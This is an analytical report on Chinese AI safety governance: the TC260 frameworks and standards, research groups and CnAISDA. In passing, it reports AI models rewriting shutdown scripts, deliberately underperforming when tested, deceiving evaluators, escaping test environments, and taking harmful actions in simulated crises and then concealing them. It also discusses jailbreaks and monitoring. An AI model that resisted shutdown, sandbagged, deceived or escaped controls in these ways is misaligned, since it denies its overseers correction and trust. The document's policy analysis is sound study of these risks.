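| Open-weight models | Flaws spread from a base model to models built on it | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Users can strip out safeguards; nobody can repair every copy |
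| Risk grading | The general idea of grading AI systems | Five levels, from three factors | The same three factors; responses must match the grade |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into two categories. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, come from the technology. Application risks come from the way people use it. Version 2.0 added derivative risks a year later, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. These include lost jobs and pressure on supplies of electricity, land and water.

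These categories help interpret Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks in his July 2026 speech. Arcesati tentatively suggested that the phrase might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. In the English contents list of version 3.0, TC260 uses "inherent" and "secondary" for its first and third risk categories. If Xi's speechwriters borrowed these terms from the committee, "inherent" did refer to the technology. That gives Arcesati's reading some support, but it doesn't prove concern about alignment, because the committee's inherent risks also include made-up answers and interrupted chip supplies.

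In 2024 the committee put loss of control last on its list, under ethical risks, after discrimination and changing views of work and family. It described the risk that AI might someday acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control. This risk was on the list from the start, although China Briefing, a business publication, credits version 2.0 with adding it.

The 2025 clause is much the same as the 2024 one. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the clause's warning that sudden leaps in intelligence "cannot be excluded", followed by self-replication, self-awareness and a contest with humanity for control. The main additions are elsewhere in the framework, where TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle and added an appendix on trustworthy AI, whose first item is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages.

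TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats the danger as a current one. Among the inherent risks of models, the committee now lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports, without naming any company or model. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to stop. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the incidents that American companies disclosed earlier in 2026.

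This is the most important change in the three versions. Engineers can test whether a model will disable its shutdown script, but nobody knows how to test whether AI will one day become self-aware. By describing loss of control as something models have already done on a small scale, the committee made it something a technical standard could cover. The preface still raises the longer-term worry, saying that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

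The new version also shows how quickly a leader's words can appear in a technical document. Its guiding principle, to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable, repeats the title of Xinhua's July commentary on Xi's speech. The clause on loss of control now lists the monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi called for. The speech had only limited influence, since TC260 had adopted the principle itself ten months before Xi spoke.

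In 2024 the committee worried that AI would greatly reduce the ability non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 wording locates the problem in the models themselves. Models learn from broad collections of text that may include the basics of weapons science, and some can also look things up in outside sources while answering. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably absorb such knowledge in modern training.

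TC260's account of the risk from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons advanced between the two versions, but its recommended measure did not. In both, it asks developers to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This is sensible, but a model that can search outside sources could still find the excluded information. Version 1.0 also recommends tracing the end use of AI systems, which would help more against a user who asks a capable model for assistance. In 2024, cyber weapons shared a clause with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own heading and warns that an agent may begin an attack unprompted while pursuing a legitimate task.

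**Open-weight models** are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Version 1.0 has a clause on flaws that pass from a base model to the products built on it, but Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They were unimpressed by version 2.0's remedy, which was only to strengthen the assessment of such flaws.

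In version 3.0, TC260 describes the central difficulty with open models more directly. Users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer can't send a correction to every copy. In the same clause, TC260 criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and leave outsiders little way to check them. This balance is technically fair, and it is also convenient for the many leading Chinese developers that release open models.

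Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, and where and how widely people use it. TC260 kept these three factors in 2026 and put more weight on matching the response to the grade. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, so a bank and a hospital might eventually grade the same model differently.

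### From a framework to individual standards

In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan called the AI Safety Standards System, which maps 24 current and future standards. The committee had already approved or begun writing some of them, including work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Others were only proposals, including standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and agent safety. For loss of control, the committee proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

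The industry ministry, MIIT, also set up an AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. The following March, the committee circulated plans for standards on subjects such as interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its answers) and risk classification, to be finished in two to three years. Although MIIT's committee writes standards for its industry and TC260 writes national ones, their subjects overlap, so a company could get two sets of advice on the same risk.

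TC260 carried out some of its plan quickly. By October 2025, several standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. A draft on classifying the security of AI applications followed the January 2026 practice guide. According to China Briefing, the draft's categories extend to physical harm, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm.

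Until 2026, a special group for emerging technologies handled most of this work alongside other subjects, such as quantum computing. On 20 March TC260 announced a working group for AI safety alone, known as WG9. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is its chair, and the four vice-chairs come from different parts of the state:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, which works under the CAC
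- Wei Kai, from CAICT, the testing institute under MIIT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

Zhou, the chair, runs a laboratory that both builds advanced models and studies how they fail, while most of the vice-chairs represent institutions that respond to attacks, investigate crimes or test products. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI.

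The committee's priorities for the year, published four days later, were more ordinary: the grading of applications, companies' ability to manage AI security, services that imitate human companions, agent safety, guardrails, and data protection. The list does not name loss of control, though agent safety is closely related and guardrails might be. However, in version 3.0, TC260 uses "guardrails" for the protections that an attacker bypasses to make a model produce illegal information, so a guardrails standard could be mainly about content security.

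WG9 is also responsible for proposing a structured system of standards. When Concordia AI wrote about the group that spring, TC260 had not yet revised its 2025 plan to match version 2.0 of the framework or the later version that came out in September.

### What counts as an AI emergency

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 released a practice guide for AI service providers on responding to AI emergencies. Xi had called for emergency systems in April, and this was an early attempt to set out what companies should do. Concordia AI found that the guide closely follows China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents.

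A provider first decides which type of incident it faces. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The third type is a cyberattack on the AI system itself, for example to alter the model or disable the service. The committee classified a model sharing hacking techniques as a content incident, alongside illegal content, so the guide treats this form of dangerous misuse as a problem with the model's output.

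Next the provider judges the severity, by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. There are four levels:

1. Especially major, such as AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security.
2. Major, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
3. Significant.
4. General.

The company then activates its response plan. It may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and it should tell regulators about significant incidents. Afterwards it reviews what happened and updates its training and test questions. To prepare for incidents, a company should have a response team, hold drills and monitor the model's inputs and outputs for warning signs.

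The guide does not mention loss of control or help with biological or chemical weapons. A model that secretly copied itself to another server would not fit easily into any of the three types unless it also leaked data or produced illegal text. Concordia AI still sees value in the guide because the teams and reporting channels that companies build for ordinary incidents could later handle worse ones. That seems right for communication but less so for containment, because suspending a service stops a chatbot from giving bad answers but may not stop a model that has already gained access to other machines.

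The guide's four levels measure how bad an incident has become, unlike the framework's five, which measure how dangerous a system could be. A system with a low risk grade could still cause a major incident if enough people relied on it.

### Following loss of control from clause to safeguard

Suppose an energy company puts a capable model in charge of balancing supply across a regional power grid, and the model begins to disregard the engineers' instructions. Version 3.0 clearly covers this behaviour, because it lists refusing instructions as an example of models' inherent risks and its principle on loss of control requires AI to always remain under human control.

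The company would then consider the grade. A power grid is a critical setting, the model is highly capable and many people depend on it, so all three factors point towards the upper levels of the 2025 scale. The factors don't produce a number, so an energy regulator would have to decide how to weigh them, or the company would have to make its own judgement.

For extreme situations, version 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning a way to cut the model off at once. It also recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages. At the power company, an engineer might have to approve any large change in supply, and a separate switch might return the grid to manual operation.

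The framework is voluntary, so it does not oblige the company to install the switch, prove that it works or report that the model ignored an instruction. Laws on critical infrastructure may impose separate duties. The committee's own examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts, which suggests that a switch offers little protection if the model can access it. A company that does not test for this could follow the recommendation exactly and still miss the problem.

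The grading is also weak on frontier risk before a model is released, because two of its three factors, the setting and the scale of use, describe how people use a system. A developer's most advanced model, if used only inside the company, would score low on scale and perhaps on setting, however capable it was. The generative AI regulation has the same gap, so the binding rules and the voluntary grading both work best after a model has been released.

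### How a voluntary text gains force

TC260's documents can affect companies without being law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is a yardstick (标尺) regulators can use to measure companies, so companies had better meet its requirements first (Chinese transcript in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The English excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) are a little softer, with regulators who "may follow" the framework. Wen also thought companies that adopt it would win users' trust.

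Regulators can go further and build a standard into a procedure, as they have with the content tests that providers must run before launching a chatbot (see the previous section). A company that fails those tests will have trouble getting its service approved, whatever the legal status of the nominally technical document that contains them.

Industry groups could also develop standards, though more slowly. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said they could collect examples of good practice for organisations that buy AI systems, then turn these into group standards and eventually national ones. Buyers might require compliance before regulators do.

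Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped draft version 3.0, said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Tang's and Li's remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the state radio's website.

The analysts Sheehan and Singer read the frameworks as a preview of regulation. They compare version 2.0 to the US standards agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. They also argue that the frameworks are mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 provides an official English translation and calls for international cooperation, but in 2025 it released the framework at a cybersecurity event in China, a week before a United Nations meeting where China launched a different AI initiative.

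Geopolitechs sees the frameworks as closer to a substitute for binding law, since the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without issuing more of it. On this view, a regulator can show that it takes a new danger seriously by adding a clause, while placing almost no burden on the industry.

Each view fits a different part of the evidence. The labelling standards took effect within nine months of being planned, and they serve the content controls that have driven most of China's binding AI rules. The 2024 framework also included loss of control. Two years later, that risk had a principle, an appendix and a list of worrying incidents, but the standard proposed for it had been reduced to an ambiguous line about guardrails in the committee's annual priorities. The frameworks seem to preview regulation where the CAC already wanted to regulate, and to substitute for it where the CAC had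 not decided or did not know how.

Lack of know-how may be the larger obstacle. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said after the release of version 3.0 that there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of guardrails. These are easier to test than a model's tendency to deceive its evaluators. Regulators could not require companies to prevent loss of control until someone developed a test that a model could not detect and evade.

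## Universities, state-backed laboratories and non-profit groups

Anyone who does develop such a test will probably work at a university or a state-backed laboratory. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Concordia AI identified 28 key groups in Chinese frontier safety research, 20 of them at universities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the companies building China's leading models generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority in its own right. In the United States, AI companies' own safety teams do much of this research.

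### Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, has the most prominent cluster of experts on catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues explain that its professors have unusual access to both officials and researchers abroad because the university trains much of China's technical elite and has worked with foreign universities since its founding.

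Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, leads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. The institute runs the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yao also heads the university's newer College of AI. Outside Tsinghua, he heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Concordia AI classes as a state-backed laboratory.

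Researchers from both of Yao's institutes worked on "Nuclear Deployed", a March 2025 paper about how AI agents behave in a crisis. The team ran 14,400 trials in which 12 leading language models made decisions in simulated emergencies, such as wars and pandemics, where being helpful, harmless and honest conflicted. Many models chose a harmful action without being told to and then tried to cover it up, and the models that reasoned better were often riskier, according to Concordia AI's summary. The trials are poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real crisis, because a model may act differently when it recognises that a crisis is fictional. But they give a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will make models safer.

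Tsinghua also has two policy institutes. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance advises on Chinese policy, studies what other governments do and holds a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which published the glossary entry on *shikong* and has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

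### State-backed laboratories and other universities

The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the frontier safety papers in Concordia AI's 2026 survey. Much of its safety work is on tools for measuring models. According to IAPS, the laboratory's OpenCompass platform is widely used to compare models and includes tests of truthfulness and resistance to hostile inputs. The laboratory's SALAD-Bench tests safety on subjects including biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and manipulation of the user.

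The laboratory also works on defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some attackers spread a jailbreak over several messages so that no single one looks dangerous. In March 2025, researchers at the laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a public university, published X-Boundary, a method that trains models to keep their internal representations of harmful and safe behaviour clearly separate. They reported that it made models more resistant to these attacks and less likely to refuse harmless questions, two aims that often conflict.

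The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also builds advanced models, but IAPS judged in 2024 that BAAI's most significant contribution to safety was bringing people together. Its annual conference has included a safety forum with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna. At the 2024 conference, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute.

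Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state body for scientific research. His work covers brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Singer and colleagues judge that it functions like a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models.

Other scholars at the academy, working with the social media company Xiaohongshu, have studied how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. They propose that a person judge a critique of the system's answer, or a critique of that critique, and so on, instead of judging the answer directly. In their experiments, people often found this easier and did it more accurately. Current AI models did badly at criticising their own work in this way, so the method still needs a lot of human labour.

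Several other public universities contribute:

- **Peking University.** A team led from the university wrote one of the best-known surveys of alignment research in 2023.
- **Fudan University, Shanghai.** Its AI governance centre, CGAIG, does policy analysis. Liu and Yuan (2026), two research assistants there, reviewed that year's international scientific assessment of AI risk in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*.
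- **Xi'an Jiaotong University.** Researchers found that certain components of models that handle both images and text react to unsafe requests before the model answers. They used these components as an alarm and cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the best-known organisation in this field outside universities and state laboratories. Its founder, Brian Tse, studied at Tsinghua, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and helped BAAI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He had earlier worked in investment banking at J.P. Morgan, according to his contributor profile on a Singapore government website (SCAI, *Brian Tse*, 2025).

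In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tse called Concordia AI an independent social enterprise and described three lines of work. Its staff take part in national standards committees and advise government bodies. They help AI laboratories and companies write safety frameworks, including one with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. They also hold forums and publish research for foreign readers.

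Since then Concordia AI has put more effort into testing. In July 2026 it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks the risks of leading models. Speakers at its Shanghai forum that month included Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue. In October its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on China's approach to safety, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

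This range of work gives Concordia AI contacts that few other groups have, but it also creates a conflict of interest. Concordia AI helps developers with their safety practices and also publishes risk ratings of models, so it may be rating its own partners. It also needs the goodwill of officials to keep its place on the committees. Both are reasons for other testers to repeat its results, though neither shows that the results are biased.

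### How researchers reach officials

A few scientists brief China's leaders in person. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. According to Concordia AI, he warned about losing control of AI at the World AI Conference that summer. The full text of these briefings is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

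Most influence is less direct, and the careers of four experts show how it works.

**Andrew Yao** relies mainly on prestige. In 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, which makes him hard for anyone in the system to dismiss. Yao has used this standing to warn, in a speech in Shanghai, that people could be "eliminated" and to describe AI as "a new species that is many, many, times more powerful than we are". He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings.

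**Xue Lan** has the closest formal ties to policymaking. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 ethics norms. Xi echoed the norms' line on human control in 2026, though the idea is too general to show that he drew on them. Xue also led the drafting of a report by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. He has been blunter abroad. In a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, he, Yao and other scientists warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

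**Fu Ying** is a diplomat, and her public statements are milder. In Paris in February 2025, she distinguished the safety of today's applications from "future AI risks" that might come with a "technological explosion". In a newspaper article that week, she argued that countries should cooperate on AI safety despite their rivalry. In 2019, she had led work on AI principles, including one that AI should be safe and controllable. As a former vice minister, she can explain foreign proposals to officials in terms they already use.

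**Zeng Yi** works for a national academy, runs a municipal institute and sits on the expert committee that Xue chaired. He also served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Of the four, he has probably done the most to connect that danger to routine model testing.

Other researchers hold joint posts. Huang Tiejun heads BAAI and is a professor at Peking University. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists him among the scientists most outspoken on safety. Zhou runs his laboratory and chairs the standards committee's working group on AI safety, so he can propose a test to the group and have his laboratory staff try it out. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the draft AI laws, served on the same UN body as Zeng.

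Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", more so than Silicon Valley and Washington. The careers above support this and also show that access depends heavily on a few senior people. A younger researcher with a worrying result would probably need one of them to pass it on.

### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, EconoTimes reported. The average in early 2024 was nearly 15 a month.

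The 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later figures are for single months, which can be skewed because researchers often publish in bursts around conference deadlines. Concordia AI limited its 2024 survey to large models and AI for science, and any change in that scope would also affect comparisons across the three years. The upward trend is still clear, because neither a burst of papers nor a change of scope could plausibly make a flat trend look like a near fourfold rise.

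Concordia AI named 11 key research groups in 2024, about 31 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. The criteria for inclusion were loose, as Tse described the 31 as groups that had published "a few papers" on AI safety. The small drop in 2026 could mean that some groups had lost interest, or only that Concordia AI had tightened its criteria.

No public breakdown shows which topics are the most common. Concordia AI's choice of papers for its surveys and newsletters gives a rough idea, although its editors naturally pick the ones they find interesting:

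| Period | Topics that Concordia AI highlighted |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Removing dangerous knowledge from models; misuse in biology and chemistry; tests for power-seeking |
| Early 2025 | Chemical misuse; supervising AI that is more capable than people; how models work internally |
| Late 2025 | Safer models for protein design; the risk that agents copy themselves |
| Early 2026 | Deception by agents; weaknesses in how they use tools; automated attacks to find flaws |

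The later entries are mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Concordia AI highlighted work on self-replicating agents in late 2025, and the topics for early 2026 come from its *AI Safety in China #25*. The standards committee similarly turned to present-day loss of control in version 3.0 of its framework, though researchers seem to have done so a few months earlier.

Monthly counts of papers don't measure quality, because a minor variation on a known attack counts the same as a new method of detecting deception. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the joint framework and tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI a significant step forward, but considered Chinese work on evaluating risks far less mature than technical safety work in the United States and Britain. Before then, Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to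 dangers such as strategic deception.

### Who pays

No one has published a figure for what China spends on frontier safety research. Most of the groups belong to public universities or state-backed laboratories, so most of the money presumably comes from the state, through salaries and research grants that were not set up for this purpose.

Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. The rapid growth in papers is consistent with this, because it shows only that established institutions can pay people to work on safety.

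Chinese donors could in principle fill the gap. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the research group Yishan Data estimated that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Companies gave about three quarters of it, and 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research. EconoTimes points out that these figures don't show how much, if any, went to AI safety. But even one thousandth of the research money would be 14.6 million yuan a year, enough to support a few small groups. The main constraint is probably a lack of donors who care about AI safety, rather than a lack of charitable money.

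Foreign foundations, which have paid for much of the independent safety research in the West, face legal obstacles in China. To fund activities there legally, the Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office in the country or work through a Chinese partner. If it uses a partner, each temporary activity must be filed with the authorities and the money must go through the partner's bank account. So a small grant to a single researcher, routine in Britain or America, needs a Chinese institution willing to take responsibility for it.

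Since a 2023 amendment, China's Charity Law has also required charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino argues that such rules, together with the lack of donors, push people towards established institutions. Companies that sell safety services are another option, but few customers will pay for research on a danger that might be years away.

There are small signs of change. In March 2025 the economic planning agency announced a venture fund for emerging technologies, which Concordia AI thought could conceivably invest in safety but was more likely to invest in development. An AI safety hub launched in Beijing in July 2026. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) describes the launch, which the host of The Cognitive Revolution attended.

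### The price of working inside the state

Dependence on the state affects which questions researchers ask. According to Singer and colleagues, universities' research priorities tend to match national objectives because their presidents are usually Party officials. Frontier safety fits those objectives well enough for now. Studying how models help people make weapons does not offend the government, but studying how the government's own use of AI might concentrate power would be much riskier for the author. Western researchers consider that a serious danger, and Chinese work on it is likely to stay limited or private.

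Researchers also have little control over what happens to their ideas. An early draft of a TC260 standard on testing generative AI referred to "long-term risks" such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. IAPS found that when the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft omitted these risks. The public record doesn't show who added or removed them.

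At the World Internet Conference, an annual state-sponsored event, an expert committee proposed a framework for governing frontier risk under the United Nations, with shared testing and early warning. According to Concordia AI, mainly experts drove this discussion, and the top leaders who spoke at the event did not take it up. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology, according to a September 2026 article carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Yao's talk of a new species differs sharply from that view, even though officials give him a platform.

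Xi's speech that July may bring researchers more support. A contributor to DigiChina's forum wanted to see whether it would speed up technical safety research or only tighten control of the industry. A dedicated public budget for safety research would be good evidence that the speech was speeding it up, but the government had not announced one by December 2026.

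## China's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes

Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight institutions that represents China in dealings with other countries' AI safety institutes (AISIs). Its members describe it as the Chinese equivalent of those institutes, but it seems mainly to hold meetings, whereas the British and American institutes test advanced models.

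### From a Beijing panel to the Paris launch

At BAAI's Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute in response to Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on extreme AI risk. The same month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July, the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan*, which many observers took as a hint that a national testing body was coming, according to AI Frontiers. The call was weak evidence of that. Singer and colleagues point out that the official explanation of the decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", but not dangerous models.

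Several groups then tried to become the national institute. An institute opened in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's municipal institute opened in Beijing in September. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. One already used CnAISDA's Chinese name but listed no people or organisations, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Also in September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as something like an AISI, according to Singer and colleagues. Rumours continued for the rest of the year about who would lead the Chinese body and what form it would take, but no official announcement came.

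In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten founding members included Britain, the United States, Canada and France. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not a member, and the public record does not show why. Observers suggested to DigiChina's contributors that Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

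CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. Xue Lan chaired the event. CnAISDA's website had gone up shortly before, in English only and with many broken links. In *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), one of the organisers, reported that more than 60 experts took part.

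The programme was broad. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, described five levels of progress towards AGI, and Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory at the industry ministry, discussed AI in farming and health care. In I-AIIG's account, two foreign guests spoke most directly about extreme risk. Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before release, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries with frontier technology.

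The organisers also shared an initiative with six proposals for international cooperation:

1. **Governance.** The United Nations would be the central forum, and AISIs would discuss common risks and exchange good practice. Countries should be able to keep track of the most advanced systems and stop dangerous models from spreading.
2. **Misuse.** Countries would work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
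3. **Severe risks.** Scientists and governments would seek agreement on risks and red lines, with early warning of systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".
4. **Openness.** Research institutions, companies and governments would share information about standards, regulation and technology.
5. **Technical safeguards.** Countries would build research networks and set up expert panels to identify and assess risks.
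6. **Help for developing countries.** Leading AI nations would support them with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal is the most notable, because the AISIs that France and India had announced a month earlier did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds", while the Chinese text proposes only early warning (预警). The English is firmer because a threshold would be a measurable level that a model could cross, and a warning need not be that specific. In both languages, the initiative is an appeal to others that sets no deadline and assigns no task to any particular Chinese body.

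### Eight members and no director

The membership has not changed since the launch:

- **Tsinghua University** provides the best-known experts and most of the contacts with officials and foreign researchers. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there.
- **Peking University** contributes technical research, including work on alignment.
- **BAAI** brings researchers together and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
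- **The Shanghai AI Laboratory** has the staff and tools to test models for severe risks.
- **The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute** does technical research and helped organise the Paris launch.
- **The Institute of Automation** of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributes Zeng's research.
- **CAICT** offers testing, experience with standards and close ties to companies.
- **The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)** is a research and support body under MIIT.

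Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had little connection with AI and had played only a small part in international AI discussions. CCID coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and also does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or might represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name and so balance the members who care most about safety. There is little evidence for either suggestion.

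It is unclear who runs the network. At the launch, its website listed ten experts but gave no roles for them. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who did most to publicise CnAISDA, was not on the list. In October 2025, eight months after the launch, AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. Presumably the members pay for its events and lend their own staff to organise them.

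The link to the government is almost as vague. Fu wrote in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but she did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the NDRC, the economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre for innovation at the NDRC, became the first official to publicly confirm the government's support, according to Concordia AI. His position fits that guess, although he did not say which part of the government he meant. Despite this support, nothing public suggests that CnAISDA can require a company to hand over a model.

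### A network without a winner

Choosing a single institute would have given one institution authority over its rivals. Several candidates had a reasonable claim. CAICT had the industry ministry's backing, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had technical staff who could test models, and Tsinghua had an international reputation. In a network, they can all use the title abroad and keep their separate work at home. Singer and colleagues argue that this also leaves the Party free to assign roles later.

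Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events at the Paris summit, was more critical of the same arrangement. It described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. It argued that this structure shows that Chinese research institutions lack unified leadership on AI safety, and that the government either had not decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. The two explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason not to choose one institution to lead.

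Under this arrangement, if CAICT judged a model safe and the Shanghai AI Laboratory judged it dangerous, nobody in CnAISDA would have clear authority to settle the disagreement. Zeng's Beijing institute and the Shanghai group that opened in July 2024 had both wanted the role but are not in the network, though Zeng takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The organization's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name puts "safety" first and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, where official policy gives the two equal weight. "Association" may also have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

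This theory is plausible, but the members' own English varied more than it implies. Zeng put development first on a slide at the United Nations, as did I-AIIG in its English report of the Paris launch. Fu put safety first but wrote "Network". Hurried translation may explain some of the variation. A Chinese institution in this field would be expected to mention both development and safety, because balancing development with *anquan* is one of Xi's central themes.

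### How it compares with other countries' institutes

**Legal status.** The British and American institutes are new organisations inside government. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its position is still insecure, since its responsibilities had not been written into law as of July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Canada and France, like China, divided the job among existing organisations, so using a network doesn't by itself show that a government doesn't care. But CnAISDA has a weaker status than the Canadian and French networks, because no ministry has published a mandate for it.

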